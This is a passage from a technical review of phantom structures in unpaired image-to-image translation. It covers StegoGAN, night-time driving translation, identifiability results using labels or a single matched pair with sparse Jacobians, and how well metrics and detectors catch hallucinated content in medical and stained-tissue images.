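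A perfect match to the target distribution would have put tumours in 60% of the outputs, and CycleGAN's rate was well below that. GANs match the target distribution only partly, and the detector may have missed faint tumours. The detector may also have produced false positives, which could account for some of StegoGAN's remaining 4.2%. Wu and colleagues do not report how often it found tumours in the real healthy scans.

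CUT, GcGAN and SRUNIT are all designed to preserve the content of the source, yet each added tumours to more than a fifth of the healthy slices. FID does not reveal these false tumours. SRUNIT's FID is almost identical to StegoGAN's, but SRUNIT produces about fourteen times as many false tumour pixels. GcGAN has the third-best FID and the most false tumour pixels.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of translation. Its text and appendix describe healthy T1 scans as the source and FLAIR scans as the target, but the caption of the results table gives the direction as FLAIR to T1. The caption is probably wrong, since the appendix describes in detail how both sets were built. The comparison between methods holds either way, but anyone reproducing the numbers needs to know the direction.

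### Choosing the weight of the mask

The network can use the open channel too much or too little, depending on the weight of the mask-sparsity loss. Wu and colleagues varied this weight on the highway data.

| Mask weight | False highway pixels per 10,000 | False positives per instance, per cent | RMSE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.7 | 26.1 | 254.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 141.2 |
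| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 77.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 23.5 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 24.4 | 86.1 |
| 0.6 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 25.2 | 103.5 |
| 0.7 | 18.8 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 110.1 |

At a weight of 0.1 the mask lets too much through, and the clean maps lose detail. At 0.6 the penalty for using the mask outweighs the reduction in loss it brings, so the network largely stops using it and the phantom highways return. They return abruptly, while RMSE and FID change gradually, so a developer who watched only those two scores could easily choose a weight at which the mask no longer prevents phantom highways. Counting phantoms directly requires a detector for the class in question, or test pairs that lack it. Wu and colleagues recommend inspecting the masks to guide the choice of weight, and concede that it needs tuning for each dataset.

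They also removed the added losses one at a time. Without the matchable-consistency loss, RMSE rose from 22.7 to 24.1 and FID from 77 to 88. Without the mask-sparsity loss, FID rose to 271, which fits the explanation that G stops learning when everything can pass through the open channel. This comparison does not include false-positive rates. They also did not test the method without noise, so the experiments do not show how much the noise contributes.

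The masks were a rough guide to the unmatchable objects. On the French maps, Wu and colleagues compared the masks with the true positions of the place names, and varied the point at which they cut the generators in two. When they cut after the first of the nine blocks, the mask covered 81% of the lettering, but only 26% of the masked area was lettering. The rest included rivers and highways, which the network also treated as unmatchable because their appearance in photographs varies so much. A cut after the eighth block gave a more precise mask, which covered 60% of the lettering and was 60% lettering, but the maps were less accurate. Wu and colleagues used the early cut for the French maps and the late one for the other two datasets.

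### Omitted tumours and independent tests

All 335 test slices were healthy, so the experiment could not show whether StegoGAN omits real tumours. There is reason to expect that it would, because G never receives a source scan with a tumour in training, and its decoder learns to draw tumours from the borrowed features, which are unavailable when the model is used. The paired L1 network of Cohen and colleagues failed to translate tumours when its training images had none. StegoGAN could therefore be dangerous for a patient with a tumour even if its false-positive rate is near zero.

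The tests also do not cover the case where tumours are merely rarer in the source set. If 20% of source scans and 80% of target scans have one, the class has an equivalent in both sets, but the adversarial loss still rewards phantoms. The mask would have to treat some tumours as matchable and send others through the open channel, although they look the same. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that unmatchability is subjective, and that with enough detail any two datasets could count as unmatchable.

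In the StegoGAN paper's examples with ordinary photographs, StegoGAN added less snow than CycleGAN when turning summer landscapes into winter ones. This is the intended behavior, because snow has no counterpart in the summer images, but snow is also much of what a user wants from a winter picture. The paper recommends the method for maps and medical images, where reliability matters more than appearance.

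Other groups have since tested StegoGAN on tasks without a deliberately missing class. *IMPLICITSTAINER* (Kataria, Knudsen and Elhabian, 2025) compared more than twenty methods for turning H&E into antibody stains, using real stains of the same tissue sections as the reference. For CK8/18, a pair of keratins, the overlap between virtual and real stain was 0.624 for both StegoGAN and CycleGAN. StegoGAN correctly left 90.4% of the unstained area unstained, and CycleGAN 91.3%. For CD3, a marker of T cells, the overlap was 0.531 for StegoGAN and 0.543 for CycleGAN. StegoGAN's mask did not suppress the stain, but it did not reduce false staining either. This would be expected if the errors come from missing information, since T cells and other lymphocytes both appear in H&E but are hard to tell apart.

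Le Bellier and Audebert (2025), in *FlowEO*, translated satellite and aerial images and then measured how well a fixed segmentation network could label the results, with overlap given in per cent.

| Translation | CycleGAN | StegoGAN |
|---|---|---|
| After a flood to before it (SpaceNet 8) | 40.7 | 38.6 |
| Radar to colour (SpaceNet 6) | 50.0 | 44.9 |
| Radar to optical (Sen1Floods11) | 42.1 | 43.4 |

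StegoGAN did worse on two of the three tasks. On SpaceNet 6 its FID was 306.5, while CycleGAN's was 132.8. Wu and colleagues saw similarly poor values when the penalty on the mask was too small, so an unsuitable weight is one possible explanation. Le Bellier and Audebert also trained every method on images of matching locations, which removes most of the difference in content that StegoGAN is designed to handle, and they did not count phantoms. The two independent tests suggest that StegoGAN is a specialised remedy, since it has shown a large benefit where a whole class is missing from the source and little or none elsewhere.

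### Invented headlights and traffic lights

Developers of self-driving cars translate daytime street scenes into night-time ones because they have more labelled daytime images and want a detector that works in the dark. Night-time photographs contain many small bright lights, so generators learn to add such lights to make a scene look like night, including red and green signals or the taillights of cars that do not exist.

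Traffic lights and cars appear in both domains, so they are not strictly unmatchable classes. However, a daytime image doesn't show how they would look at night, including which lamps would be lit. *Bridging Day and Night* (February 2026) calls the resulting phantoms target-class hallucinations, where a target class is any kind of object that the dataset's annotators labelled.

The method builds on UNSB, which translates an image in several steps. At each step, the generator predicts the finished night-time image, then mixes this prediction with the current image and some noise to make the input for the next step. The method adds a way to detect phantoms during training and two losses to suppress them.

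Detection uses a discriminator with two outputs. One assesses the image's style, as usual, and the other, a segmentation head, labels each pixel as background or one of the annotated classes. The segmentation head needs pixel-level labels for training, but driving datasets often provide only rectangular boxes around objects. The researchers therefore used SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation network, to outline the object in each box. To filter out poor outlines, they enlarged each box by 10%, ran SAM2 again and kept the outline only if the two results overlapped by more than 90%.

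The segmentation head learns from real night-time images and then examines the translated ones. The daytime annotations already record where the real cars and traffic lights are. If the head finds one anywhere else, the translation must have added it. The first loss penalises such findings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{hl} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B}\sum_{c} P_c(p)^2$$

where B is the set of background pixels and P_c(p) is the probability that pixel p belongs to class c. Because this works on single pixels, it can register a lone headlight that a detector of whole cars would miss.

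The second loss acts on the generator's internal features. For each class, the method keeps a prototype, a running average of the features of real night-time examples. Wherever the segmentation head detects a phantom, the loss pulls the output's features towards those of the source image at the same position and pushes them away from the prototypes and from other parts of the source. This is CUT's patch loss with the prototypes added as negative examples, applied only to the pixels flagged as phantoms.

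The researchers tested the method on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They trained object detectors on real daytime images and translated ones, then tested the detectors on 3,929 real night-time images. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more real objects with fewer false alarms. MGUIT, the best earlier method overall, also uses the annotated boxes, but only to improve the objects inside them.

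| Training images for the detector | Average precision, all classes | Average precision, traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Real daytime images only | 13.75 | 8.28 |
| With CycleGAN translations | 13.16 | 4.60 |
| With CUT translations | 14.10 | 5.36 |
| With UNSB translations | 14.27 | 5.93 |
| With MGUIT translations | 15.08 | 6.18 |
| New method, neither loss | 14.11 | 5.48 |
| New method, segmentation loss only | 15.55 | 7.01 |
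| New method, prototype loss only | 16.43 | 7.45 |
| New method, both losses | 17.40 | 8.55 |
| Real night-time images | 17.86 | 11.93 |

For traffic lights, training on images from any earlier method made the detector worse than using no translated images, and CycleGAN's images cut its score almost by half. Only the complete method improved on plain daytime images, but the gain was small and the score remained far below that from training on real night-time images. Across all classes, the complete method came close to training on real night-time images. Without its two losses, it did about as well as ordinary UNSB, so the improvement comes from the losses, not the stepwise translation.

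The paper does not count phantoms, and these scores measure them only through their effect on a detector. The scores do help check whether the generator lowered the first loss by fooling the segmentation head with a faint pattern instead of removing the false lights. False lights left in the images would have misled the detectors trained on those images, and the results show little sign of that.

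The method requires boxes in both domains, but only during training. It covers only the annotated classes, so an invented street lamp is not penalised if nobody labelled street lamps. The boxes record which objects are real, information that StegoGAN lacks, so the method can penalise a false traffic light without discouraging the real one beside it. A medical version would need experts to mark the tumours in both sets of training scans.

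## What extra information makes the correct translation unique (2024 to 2026)

Source-comparison penalties and StegoGAN's mask make some phantom structures less likely, but neither comes with a proof that only the correct translation remains. Such a proof must establish identifiability, which means that the correct translation G* is the training criterion's only optimum, ignoring differences on images that have probability zero. The CycleGAN loss does not identify G* because measure-preserving automorphisms turn one perfect solution into many.

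A single optimum can still be the wrong translation. De Bézenac and colleagues recast translation as an optimal transport problem, whose only solution is the map that moves the images least. In the earlier example with single numbers, that solution is 10 + 2x, even if the correct translation is 10 − 2x. Identifying the correct translation requires information from outside the two collections.

Identifiability also concerns only the optimum, not whether training reaches it.

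### Matching labelled subgroups

Shrestha and Fu take the extra information from labels. Their method, diversified distribution matching, sorts both collections by a trait that the translation should leave alone, such as the type of shoe in a picture. The labels do not reveal which images match. Each label u_i gets its own discriminator in each domain, so the adversarial loss for G becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{I} P(u_i)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y|u_i}[\log D_Y^{(i)}(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x|u_i}[\log(1 - D_Y^{(i)}(G(x)))]\Big)$$

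F has a matching loss, and the cycle loss stays. A single generator G has to satisfy all the discriminators without receiving the label, and a user needs no labels after training.

With a discriminator for each label, an automorphism leaves the translation ambiguous only if it preserves the distribution of every subgroup. Suppose the source numbers are an equal mix of two labelled normal distributions, centred at −0.6 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The mix still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and changing x to −x still preserves it. But the correct translation, 10 + 2x, centres the second subgroup at 11.2, while the flipped one centres it at 8.8, and the discriminator for that label can detect the difference. Each subgroup has its own flip, −1.2 − x for the first and 1.2 − x for the second, but these are different functions, and neither preserves both subgroups.

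A short calculation excludes every other smooth reshuffling φ as well. If φ preserves both densities p₁ and p₂, then p_i(x) = p_i(φ(x))|φ′(x)| for each of them, and dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)} = \frac{p_2(\varphi(x))}{p_1(\varphi(x))}$$

Here the ratio is e^{1.875x}, which takes each value only once, so φ(x) must equal x.

For images, this means that a reshuffling can exchange two groups of images only if they are equally common under every label. Take the healthy and diseased twins again, with tumours in half of all images. If tumours appear in 70% of the images with one label and 30% of those with the other, swapping the twins reverses the two percentages, and both discriminators can detect the change. The label must be correlated with the diagnosis but need not be the diagnosis itself. If tumours appear in half the images under each label, the labels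 don't prevent the swap.

Labelling the tumours themselves also lets training compare healthy scans only with healthy scans, so the generator no longer has to invent or remove tumours when they are more common in one collection than the other.

The general theorem requires the subgroups to be sufficiently diverse. For any two separate regions of image space (each open and in one piece), at least one label must give them different probabilities. Shrestha and Fu prove that G* is then the only optimum. If any given pair of subgroups fails the condition with probability at most ρ, the method succeeds with probability at least

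$$1 - \rho^{I(I-1)/2}$$

With ρ = 0.5 and four labels, that is 98%, although the proof treats the pairs as independent even when they share a subgroup. A second theorem shows that small violations cause limited error: if the regions that the labels fail to separate are at most r wide, the translation error is at most 2rL, where L limits how much G* can stretch distances.

The condition is much harder to meet with images than with single numbers. If two subgroups in a plane each have a round normal distribution, reflecting every point across the line through their centres leaves both distributions unchanged. In D dimensions, ruling out all such reflections takes at least D + 1 round normal distributions of equal spread, and even a 32 by 32 image has 1,024 dimensions. Real subgroups don't have such simple distributions and may be more informative, but a handful of labels gives little reason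 to be confident that the condition holds.

Labels that divide the images cleanly don't guarantee a unique translation either. If every image is plainly a 7 or plainly not, a generator could turn each 7 into a 7 but swap slanted 7s with upright ones, because the discriminators for the other digits never receive a 7. Labels for whether a tumour is present would likewise preserve the diagnosis but not the tumour's position.

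The experiments went better than this might suggest. The hardest tasks included a 90-degree rotation, where a network's tendency to make small changes does not help. Shrestha and Fu measured the error with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look (lower is better). For turning upright digits into rotated ones, with the ten digits as labels, their method scored 0.11 and plain CycleGAN scored 0.34. For turning line drawings into rotated photographs of shoes, with four types of shoe as labels, the scores were 0.29 and 0.43. ZeroDIM, an earlier method that received the same labels, scored 0.38 on the shoes, so access to labels does not explain the whole improvement. For a task with faces, they used CLIP, a public network that compares images with text, to label each picture by sex and hair colour.

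### Flow matching and diffusion models

Newer generators do not remove the ambiguity. A flow-matching network learns a velocity that moves each source image along a continuous path to the target domain. Like a diffusion model, it may match the target distribution more closely than a GAN, but a closer match does not show which of several perfectly matching maps is correct. If each image is a single number, the paths cannot cross, so the numbers keep their order and the result is 10 + 2x, whether or not that is correct.

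In *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, Shrestha and Fu (2025) found that ordinary flow matching made the same errors in practice, turning photographs of people into cartoons of unrelated people. Adding labels was not straightforward. The usual training method draws a straight line from a source image to a random target image and teaches the network the velocity along it. Where lines from two subgroups cross, the network can learn only an average velocity, and the paths rebound into the wrong subgroup.

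Their remedy is to bend the lines:

$$I(x, y, t) = (1-t)x + ty + t(1-t)\,\gamma(x, y, t)$$

The time t runs from 0 to 1, and γ is a small network. The last term is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so each path still starts at x and ends at y. Training first adjusts γ to keep the subgroups apart, then fits one velocity to all the paths. On artificial three-dimensional data, where the correct translation sends x to −x, the average error fell from 10.1 with straight paths to 3.2 with curved ones.

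The table shows results for turning face photographs into cartoons, with sex as the only label. DreamSim estimates how different the source and output look to people. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | FID | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 31.1 | 0.63 |
| GAN with labelled subgroups | 26.2 | 0.58 |
| Flow matching, no labels | 43.2 | 0.66 |
| Flow matching, labels and straight lines | 22.7 | 0.60 |
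| Flow matching, labels and curved lines | 22.2 | 0.59 |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the labels. Bending the lines changed DreamSim by 0.01, while the standard deviation between images was about 0.05. The proof also does not cover the version that produced these results. It requires sufficiently diverse subgroups, but the practical version assumes that the subgroups never overlap. Such subgroups cannot meet the diversity condition, for the same reason as in the example of the slanted and upright 7s.

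Cycle-consistency has carried over to diffusion models. In *CycleDiff*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model for each domain and linked the two with two translation networks that work at every denoising step. They weight the cycle and identity terms as Zhu and colleagues did in 2017. They write that the cycle loss "is not enough to recover all textural and structural information", and add a loss based on VGG16 features. But this loss also compares the source with its reconstruction, so a hidden signal could satisfy it too.

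CycleDiff preserved more content than CycleGAN. When Zou and colleagues translated photographs of faces into maps of facial features, CycleDiff's maps had a 30.6% overlap with the true maps, compared with 14.7% for CycleGAN's. The choice of generator therefore affects the result, as Galanti and colleagues also found with networks of different depths, but the loss still allows the same reshufflings.

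### One matched pair and a sparse Jacobian

Labelling every image can be expensive, and for some data nobody knows which labels would help. In May 2026, Shrestha and colleagues proved that one matched pair can replace the labels if the correct translation has a sparse Jacobian.

The Jacobian of G is a table of slopes,

$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial G_i(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

in which each entry gives the effect of a slight change in input value j on output value i. It is sparse if most entries are zero, meaning that each output value depends on only a few input values. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees is an extreme case, since every output pixel copies exactly one input pixel.

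The theorem requires a pattern of zeros in which, for every input value k, some set of output values all depend on k and share no other input. Suppose each output pixel in a row depends on the input pixel at the same position and that pixel's two neighbours. Outputs k − 1 and k + 1 then both depend on input k and share no other input, so the condition holds away from the ends of the row. The condition fails if every output pixel depends on the whole input image.

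Among all invertible maps that match the target distribution and translate the one known pair correctly, the criterion selects the map whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries on average. The proof that this map is G* has three steps.

1. An earlier theorem about separating mixed signals shows that minimising the non-zero entries leaves little freedom. The learned map can differ from G* only by reordering the source values and passing each one through an invertible function of its own. This step also needs a technical condition that the slopes vary enough from image to image.
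2. Matching the distributions restricts those functions. Only two smooth functions can turn one continuous distribution of single numbers into another, one increasing and one decreasing. With D values there are at most 2^D choices of function and D! orderings, a finite number of candidates. For D = 2, that makes eight.
3. The matched pair eliminates the wrong candidates. A flip leaves only one value unchanged, the median, and a wrong ordering fits the pair only if its values happen to satisfy an exact equation. A randomly chosen pair has zero probability of either coincidence.

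In the example with single numbers, the pair (1.5, 13) rules out 10 − 2x, which would give 7. Only the pair (0, 10) would fail to distinguish the two maps, because both send 0 to 10.

Requiring a sparse Jacobian is the main thing that makes the translation unique, because one pair alone would leave infinitely many possible maps. For example, if a generator swaps healthy images with their diseased counterparts, every pixel it produces in the tumour area has to depend on whether a tumour is present. Those pixels then depend on one another, which adds non-zero entries to the Jacobian.

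### Penalising the Jacobian in practice

For 1,024 input and output values, the Jacobian has more than a million entries, and computing it exactly takes about a thousand passes through the network for each image. Shrestha and colleagues instead change a few randomly chosen input values at once and measure how much of the output moves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sp}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left\|\frac{G(x + \delta z) - G(x)}{\delta}\right\|_1$$

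The mask z has S random non-zero entries, and δ is 0.01. Each mask needs only two passes. They proved that counting the output values that move, averaging over many masks and multiplying by D/S never overestimates the number of non-zero entries. The estimate is at least

$$1 - \frac{(S-1)(T-1)}{2(D-1)}$$

times the true number, where T is the largest number of inputs that affect any one output. With D = 1,024 and S = 20, this guarantees 92% of the true number if T is 10, but only 8% if T is 100.

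The training loss also differs from the theorem by adding up the sizes of the changes instead of counting them. It tests only small changes, so a generator that switches abruptly from drawing no tumour to drawing one would be penalised mainly on the few images close to the switching point.

The full loss combines this penalty with an adversarial loss, the squared error on the known pairs, and the half of the cycle loss that compares F(G(x)) with x. Shrestha and colleagues also had to replace the network's instance normalisation, which rescales each channel using the whole image and so makes every output depend on every input.

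They repeated the two rotation tasks, using one matched pair for the digits and ten for the shoes. The digit column gives the root-mean-square error, and the shoe column gives LPIPS.

| Method | Extra information | Digits | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | none | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| CUT | none | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Labelled subgroups | a label for every image | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Sparse Jacobian | 1 pair for digits, 10 for shoes | 0.20 | 0.32 |

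CycleGAN's 0.65 on the shoes appears to come from the version with an identity loss, which discourages the rotation this task requires. Plain CycleGAN scored 0.43 in the 2024 paper, so the new method's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table.

The best evidence for the theorem is a test on the digits in which Shrestha and colleagues removed parts of the loss. With neither the pair nor the sparsity penalty, the error was 0.50. It was 0.63 with only the penalty, 0.65 with only the pair, and 0.20 with both. Neither helped alone, as expected from the proof. The choice of pair had some influence. Over five runs with different pairs and less than half the usual training, the error averaged 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

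They got a similar result with single-cell measurements. Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so scientists can rarely take a second kind of measurement from it. One matched pair improved the translation between two kinds of measurement only when combined with the sparsity penalty.

A single pair was not enough on the shoes. LPIPS was 0.400 with one pair, 0.390 with two, 0.379 with five and 0.320 with ten, while StarGAN v2 scored 0.39 without any pairs. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the need for more pairs to imperfect training and Jacobians that are only approximately sparse. They say that up to ten pairs usually suffice for "sensible results" with images of 128 by 128 pixels. However, a pretrained encoder had first compressed each shoe image to 16 by 16 positions with four numbers each. The network therefore translated 1,024 numbers instead of 49,152, and the penalty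 applied to this compressed code, not to the pixels. Ten pairs may not be enough for a pathology image in which single nuclei matter.

### When the source does not determine the target

Both theorems assume that every source image has exactly one correct translation and that G* is invertible. They also assume that translating the whole source collection correctly would reproduce the target distribution, either overall or within each labelled subgroup. If tumours appear in 50% of source scans and 80% of target scans, the output of G* does not match the target distribution, so the single-pair criterion rules out the correct translation. A class that cannot be matched between the two collections, such as place names on a map, has the same effect.

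For virtual staining, the most serious assumption is that a correct map exists. If two patients' tissue looks identical in H&E but only the first patient's cells carry HER2, there is no G* to identify, and neither theorem protects against false staining. A matched pair from the first patient would only train the generator to stain the second patient's cells as well.

Suppose one H&E appearance is equally common in HER2-positive and HER2-negative tumours. An ordinary CycleGAN could match the pooled target images by staining half of these patches according to some irrelevant detail. Training with HER2 labels would not make the correct stain predictable from H&E, but it might reveal the problem. With separate discriminators for positive and negative tumours, the generator would have to stain all of these patches from positive tumours and none from negative ones, which it cannot do from H&E alone.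 A persistent failure to match both groups would then suggest that the source lacks the necessary information, although poor training could cause the same failure.

When an image has several correct translations, the details it does not determine must come from another source. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, treat each image as a combination of content, which the domains share, and style, which belongs to one domain. They prove that a network can separate the two from unmatched images if content and style are statistically independent and the styles differ enough between domains. To translate an image, the network keeps its content and takes the style from another image in the target domain. This is harmless when the style is the colour of a background. If the style included the HER2 staining pattern, that pattern would come from a different patient's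 slide, and the independence assumption would mean that the tissue structure carried no information about it.

Invertibility can also fail in the other direction, when the stained image cannot show everything in the source. In both methods, as in CycleGAN, the generator can then lower the cycle loss by hiding the missing information in the stained image. The Jacobian penalty might discourage this, because the patterns that Chu and colleagues found spread far beyond the object they encoded, but Shrestha and colleagues did not test whether it does.

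The theorems are more promising for stains that the source image determines. The kidney membranes that CycleGAN misplaced are one candidate, because networks trained on pairs reproduced them correctly from H&E. Whether a line is a membrane or a brush border depends mostly on the cells next to it, so a sparse Jacobian is plausible. The few matched pairs would have to show the same section before and after restaining, because the single-pair theorem applies only to exact pairs and neighbouring sections don't match exactly. No published study has tested either method on stained tissue. A laboratory would also need aligned pairs, probably far more than ten, to find out whether the source determines the stain.

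## Finding phantom structures in finished images (2021 to 2026)

When nothing guarantees that a network has learned the correct translation, someone has to check the finished images. Most papers rely on scores that barely change, or even improve, when an image contains a phantom structure.

FID passes real target images and generated ones through Inception, a network that learned to classify ordinary photographs, and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

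$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where r stands for real and g for generated. KID compares the same features with a formula that does not assume a normal distribution. Neither score uses the source images, so a phantom lowers both if it makes the outputs more typical of the target collection.

Suppose a single feature is 1 for a scan with a tumour and 0 for a scan without one. If 80% of target scans and 50% of faithful translations show a tumour, the means differ by 0.3 and the standard deviations by 0.1, so the faithful translations have an FID of 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. A generator that adds tumours until 80% of its outputs have one gets an FID of 0. Its KID is also zero, apart from sampling error.

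In *HistDiT*, Saleem, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to turn H&E images into HER2 stains. A version that received only a general summary of each H&E image, without a map of its structures, produced what they call "severe structural hallucinations". Yet it scored better than pyramid Pix2Pix on FID (81.5 against 167.4, where lower is better) and slightly better on SSIM. It did worse only on scores closer to a direct comparison, such as PSNR.

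### How an average hides a lesion

Average pixel error does compare the output with the true image, but it spreads a small error over the whole picture. Suppose a phantom covers 0.5% of a 256 by 256 image, which is about 330 pixels, or a disc 20 pixels across. It changes the brightness there by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ordinary error elsewhere averages 0.05. The average over the whole image is

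$$0.995 \times 0.05 + 0.005 \times 0.3 = 0.0513$$

which is only 2.5% more than without the phantom. A harmless difference in tint that raised the error everywhere from 0.050 to 0.052 would count for more.

PSNR squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight, but the phantom still has little effect on the score. *Generative AI for Misalignment-Resistant Virtual Staining to Accelerate Histopathology Workflows* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 22.9 dB for its virtual stains. At that level, the phantom lowers an image's PSNR by less than 0.4 dB. If one test image in twenty contains such a phantom, the average over the test set falls by about 0.02 dB.

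Saleem and colleagues point out that SSIM is also weak on stained slides, because the bright background raises the score and masks errors in the tissue. They propose a version that keeps only the structural part of the formula, but their hallucinating network still scored higher on it than pyramid Pix2Pix, by 0.492 to 0.473.

Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues (2026) show what these scores can miss in *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining*. They trained five types of unpaired GAN, including CycleGAN, and one diffusion model to turn H&E images of mouse liver into Sirius Red, a stain for collagen. They varied the network's size and the amount of training data, which gave 54 combinations. A separate program then measured how much of the tissue was collagen in the real and virtual slides of five test mice.

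Two CycleGANs that differed only in size had nearly the same SSIM, 0.334 and 0.342. But the network that scored 0.334 got the collagen share wrong by 0.8 percentage points on average, and the one that scored 0.342 by 8.5. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that five mice are too few to rank individual networks reliably. Across all 54 combinations, the rankings by FID and by collagen error had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. FID can therefore help detect a failed training run, but it is a poor way to choose among networks that all produce convincing images.

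### What a realism test measures

Developers often also ask experts to tell virtual images from real ones. Ma and colleagues, whose study *Nature Communications* published in 2026, mixed 250 virtual H&E images with 250 real ones and asked an experienced pathologist which were real. They repeated the test with PAS-AB, another tissue stain. The pathologist was right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. (The abstract speaks of pathologists in the plural, but the results describe only one.)

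HKUST, the researchers' own university, takes this as evidence of no significant "diagnostic difference" in its summary, *Generative AI for misalignment-resistant virtual staining to accelerate histopathology workflows* (2026). But the pathologist did not diagnose anything in this test. If someone replaced every virtual image with a real slide from a different patient, no expert could do better than chance on this test, yet every image would show the wrong tissue. The theorem of Moriakov and colleagues allows this kind of error.

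The same project does include evidence about content. HKUST reports that when the network turned H&E into fluorescent antibody images, the nuclei in its outputs had an overlap score of 0.422 with those in the real images, where 1 would be perfect. This was the best result of any method in the comparison, and some of the shortfall may come from the program that outlined the nuclei. The network learned from roughly matched pairs, so neither result is a test of cycle-consistency.

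Saleem and colleagues gave immunologists the H&E image alongside each real or virtual HER2 image. In principle, an expert could then notice a structure that the H&E image lacks. But the real HER2 images came from sections 4 to 5 micrometres away and did not match the H&E exactly either, so the experts could not use a mismatch to identify the virtual images. Saleem and colleagues write that the experts could not consistently tell real images from virtual ones, but do not give the number of experts or their accuracy.

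Siddiqui and colleagues asked three readers to rate, from 1 to 4, how plausible the collagen in a virtual image was given its H&E source. The three readers' average ratings were 2.7, 3.2 and 3.7 for the network with the lowest collagen error, and 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7 for the one with the highest. Experts who can see the source can evidently recognise gross failures. However, these two networks were the extremes of the study, and collagen that looks plausible may still be false.

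### Errors that agree with the measurement

Researchers who reconstruct images from scanner data can define a phantom more precisely, because they know how the data are produced. Apart from noise, a true image y produces a measurement x = A(y), where A is a known operation such as blurring. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) report in *CHEM* that Bhadra and colleagues used this knowledge in tomography in 2021 to compute hallucination maps, which mark features demonstrably absent from the measurements.

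In 2024, Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues proposed the Hallucination Index, which rates a whole model. It is the Hellinger distance between the distribution of reconstructed images and a reference distribution free of hallucinations (0 if the two are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). The calculation treats both distributions as normal, and the index does not locate the phantoms.

Some errors agree exactly with the measurement. Suppose A records only the average of two neighbouring pixels, and both have a true value of 0.5. A reconstruction of 0.8 and 0.8 has an average of 0.8, so applying A reveals the error. A reconstruction of 0.2 and 0.8 is also wrong, but its average is 0.5, so applying A does not reveal the error. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) call errors that contradict the measurement intrinsic and those that agree with it extrinsic.

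They wanted examples of both, with known positions, to test scores and train detectors. Labelling real errors by hand had proved unreliable: two experts who marked hallucinations in 50 images reached an agreement of only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. HalluGen therefore creates the errors itself. It uses a diffusion model that reconstructs a brain MRI scan from a degraded copy in many small steps. For intrinsic errors, each step is

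$$y_{t-1} = \mu(y_t) - \lambda\nabla\|(1-m)\odot(x - A(\hat{y}))\|^2 + \gamma\nabla\|m\odot(x - A(\hat{y}))\|^2$$

where μ(y_t) is the model's ordinary denoising step, ŷ is its current estimate of the finished image, and m is 1 inside a few chosen patches and 0 elsewhere. The term with the minus sign pulls the image towards the measurement outside the patches, and the term with the plus sign pushes it away inside them. For extrinsic errors, HalluGen keeps the pull everywhere but pushes the patches away from the true image. The diffusion model keeps the result realistic in both cases.

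Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues took 1,450 high-quality brain slices and degraded them to resemble scans from a cheap, low-field machine. They made three reconstructions of each slice, one ordinary, one with intrinsic errors and one with extrinsic errors, for a total of 4,350 images. The altered patches were 16 to 24 pixels wide and covered between 0.4% and 0.9% of the image. Inside these patches, the overlap between tissue types in the output and the true scan fell from 0.86 to about 0.36, while FID rose only from 0.32 to around 0.4. Two experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right 50.5% of the time.

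The table shows how well several scores separated altered images from ordinary reconstructions. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random image with hallucinations as worse than a random one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column uses 300 hand-labelled outputs from three existing restoration networks. LPIPS and SHAFE compare images using the internal features of a pretrained network.

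| Method | Needs the true image | AUC, intrinsic | AUC, extrinsic | AUC, real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | yes | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | yes | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LPIPS | yes | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE, best version on real outputs | yes | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Trained detector | no | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The standard scores did little better than guessing even with the true image available. SHAFE, which Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues developed, avoids the dilution by giving the worst patches more weight:

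$$\text{SHAFE} = \sum_i w_i\delta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\delta_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\delta_j/\tau)}$$

Here δ_i is the difference between the features of patch i in the output and in the true image. Suppose one patch in 256 has a difference of 0.5 and the others 0.05. That one patch raises an ordinary average only from 0.050 to 0.052, but it raises SHAFE with τ = 0.1 to 0.17.

The detector is a small network that receives the measurement and the reconstruction but not the true image. Its AUC of 0.73 on real outputs is useful for research but weak for clinical use. If its scores followed two normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the hallucinations would also flag about half of the good images. Unreliable hand labels may have lowered this AUC. The paper is also unclear about the two higher AUCs, since it says the detector trained on all 4,350 images but describes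 702 test images as held out.

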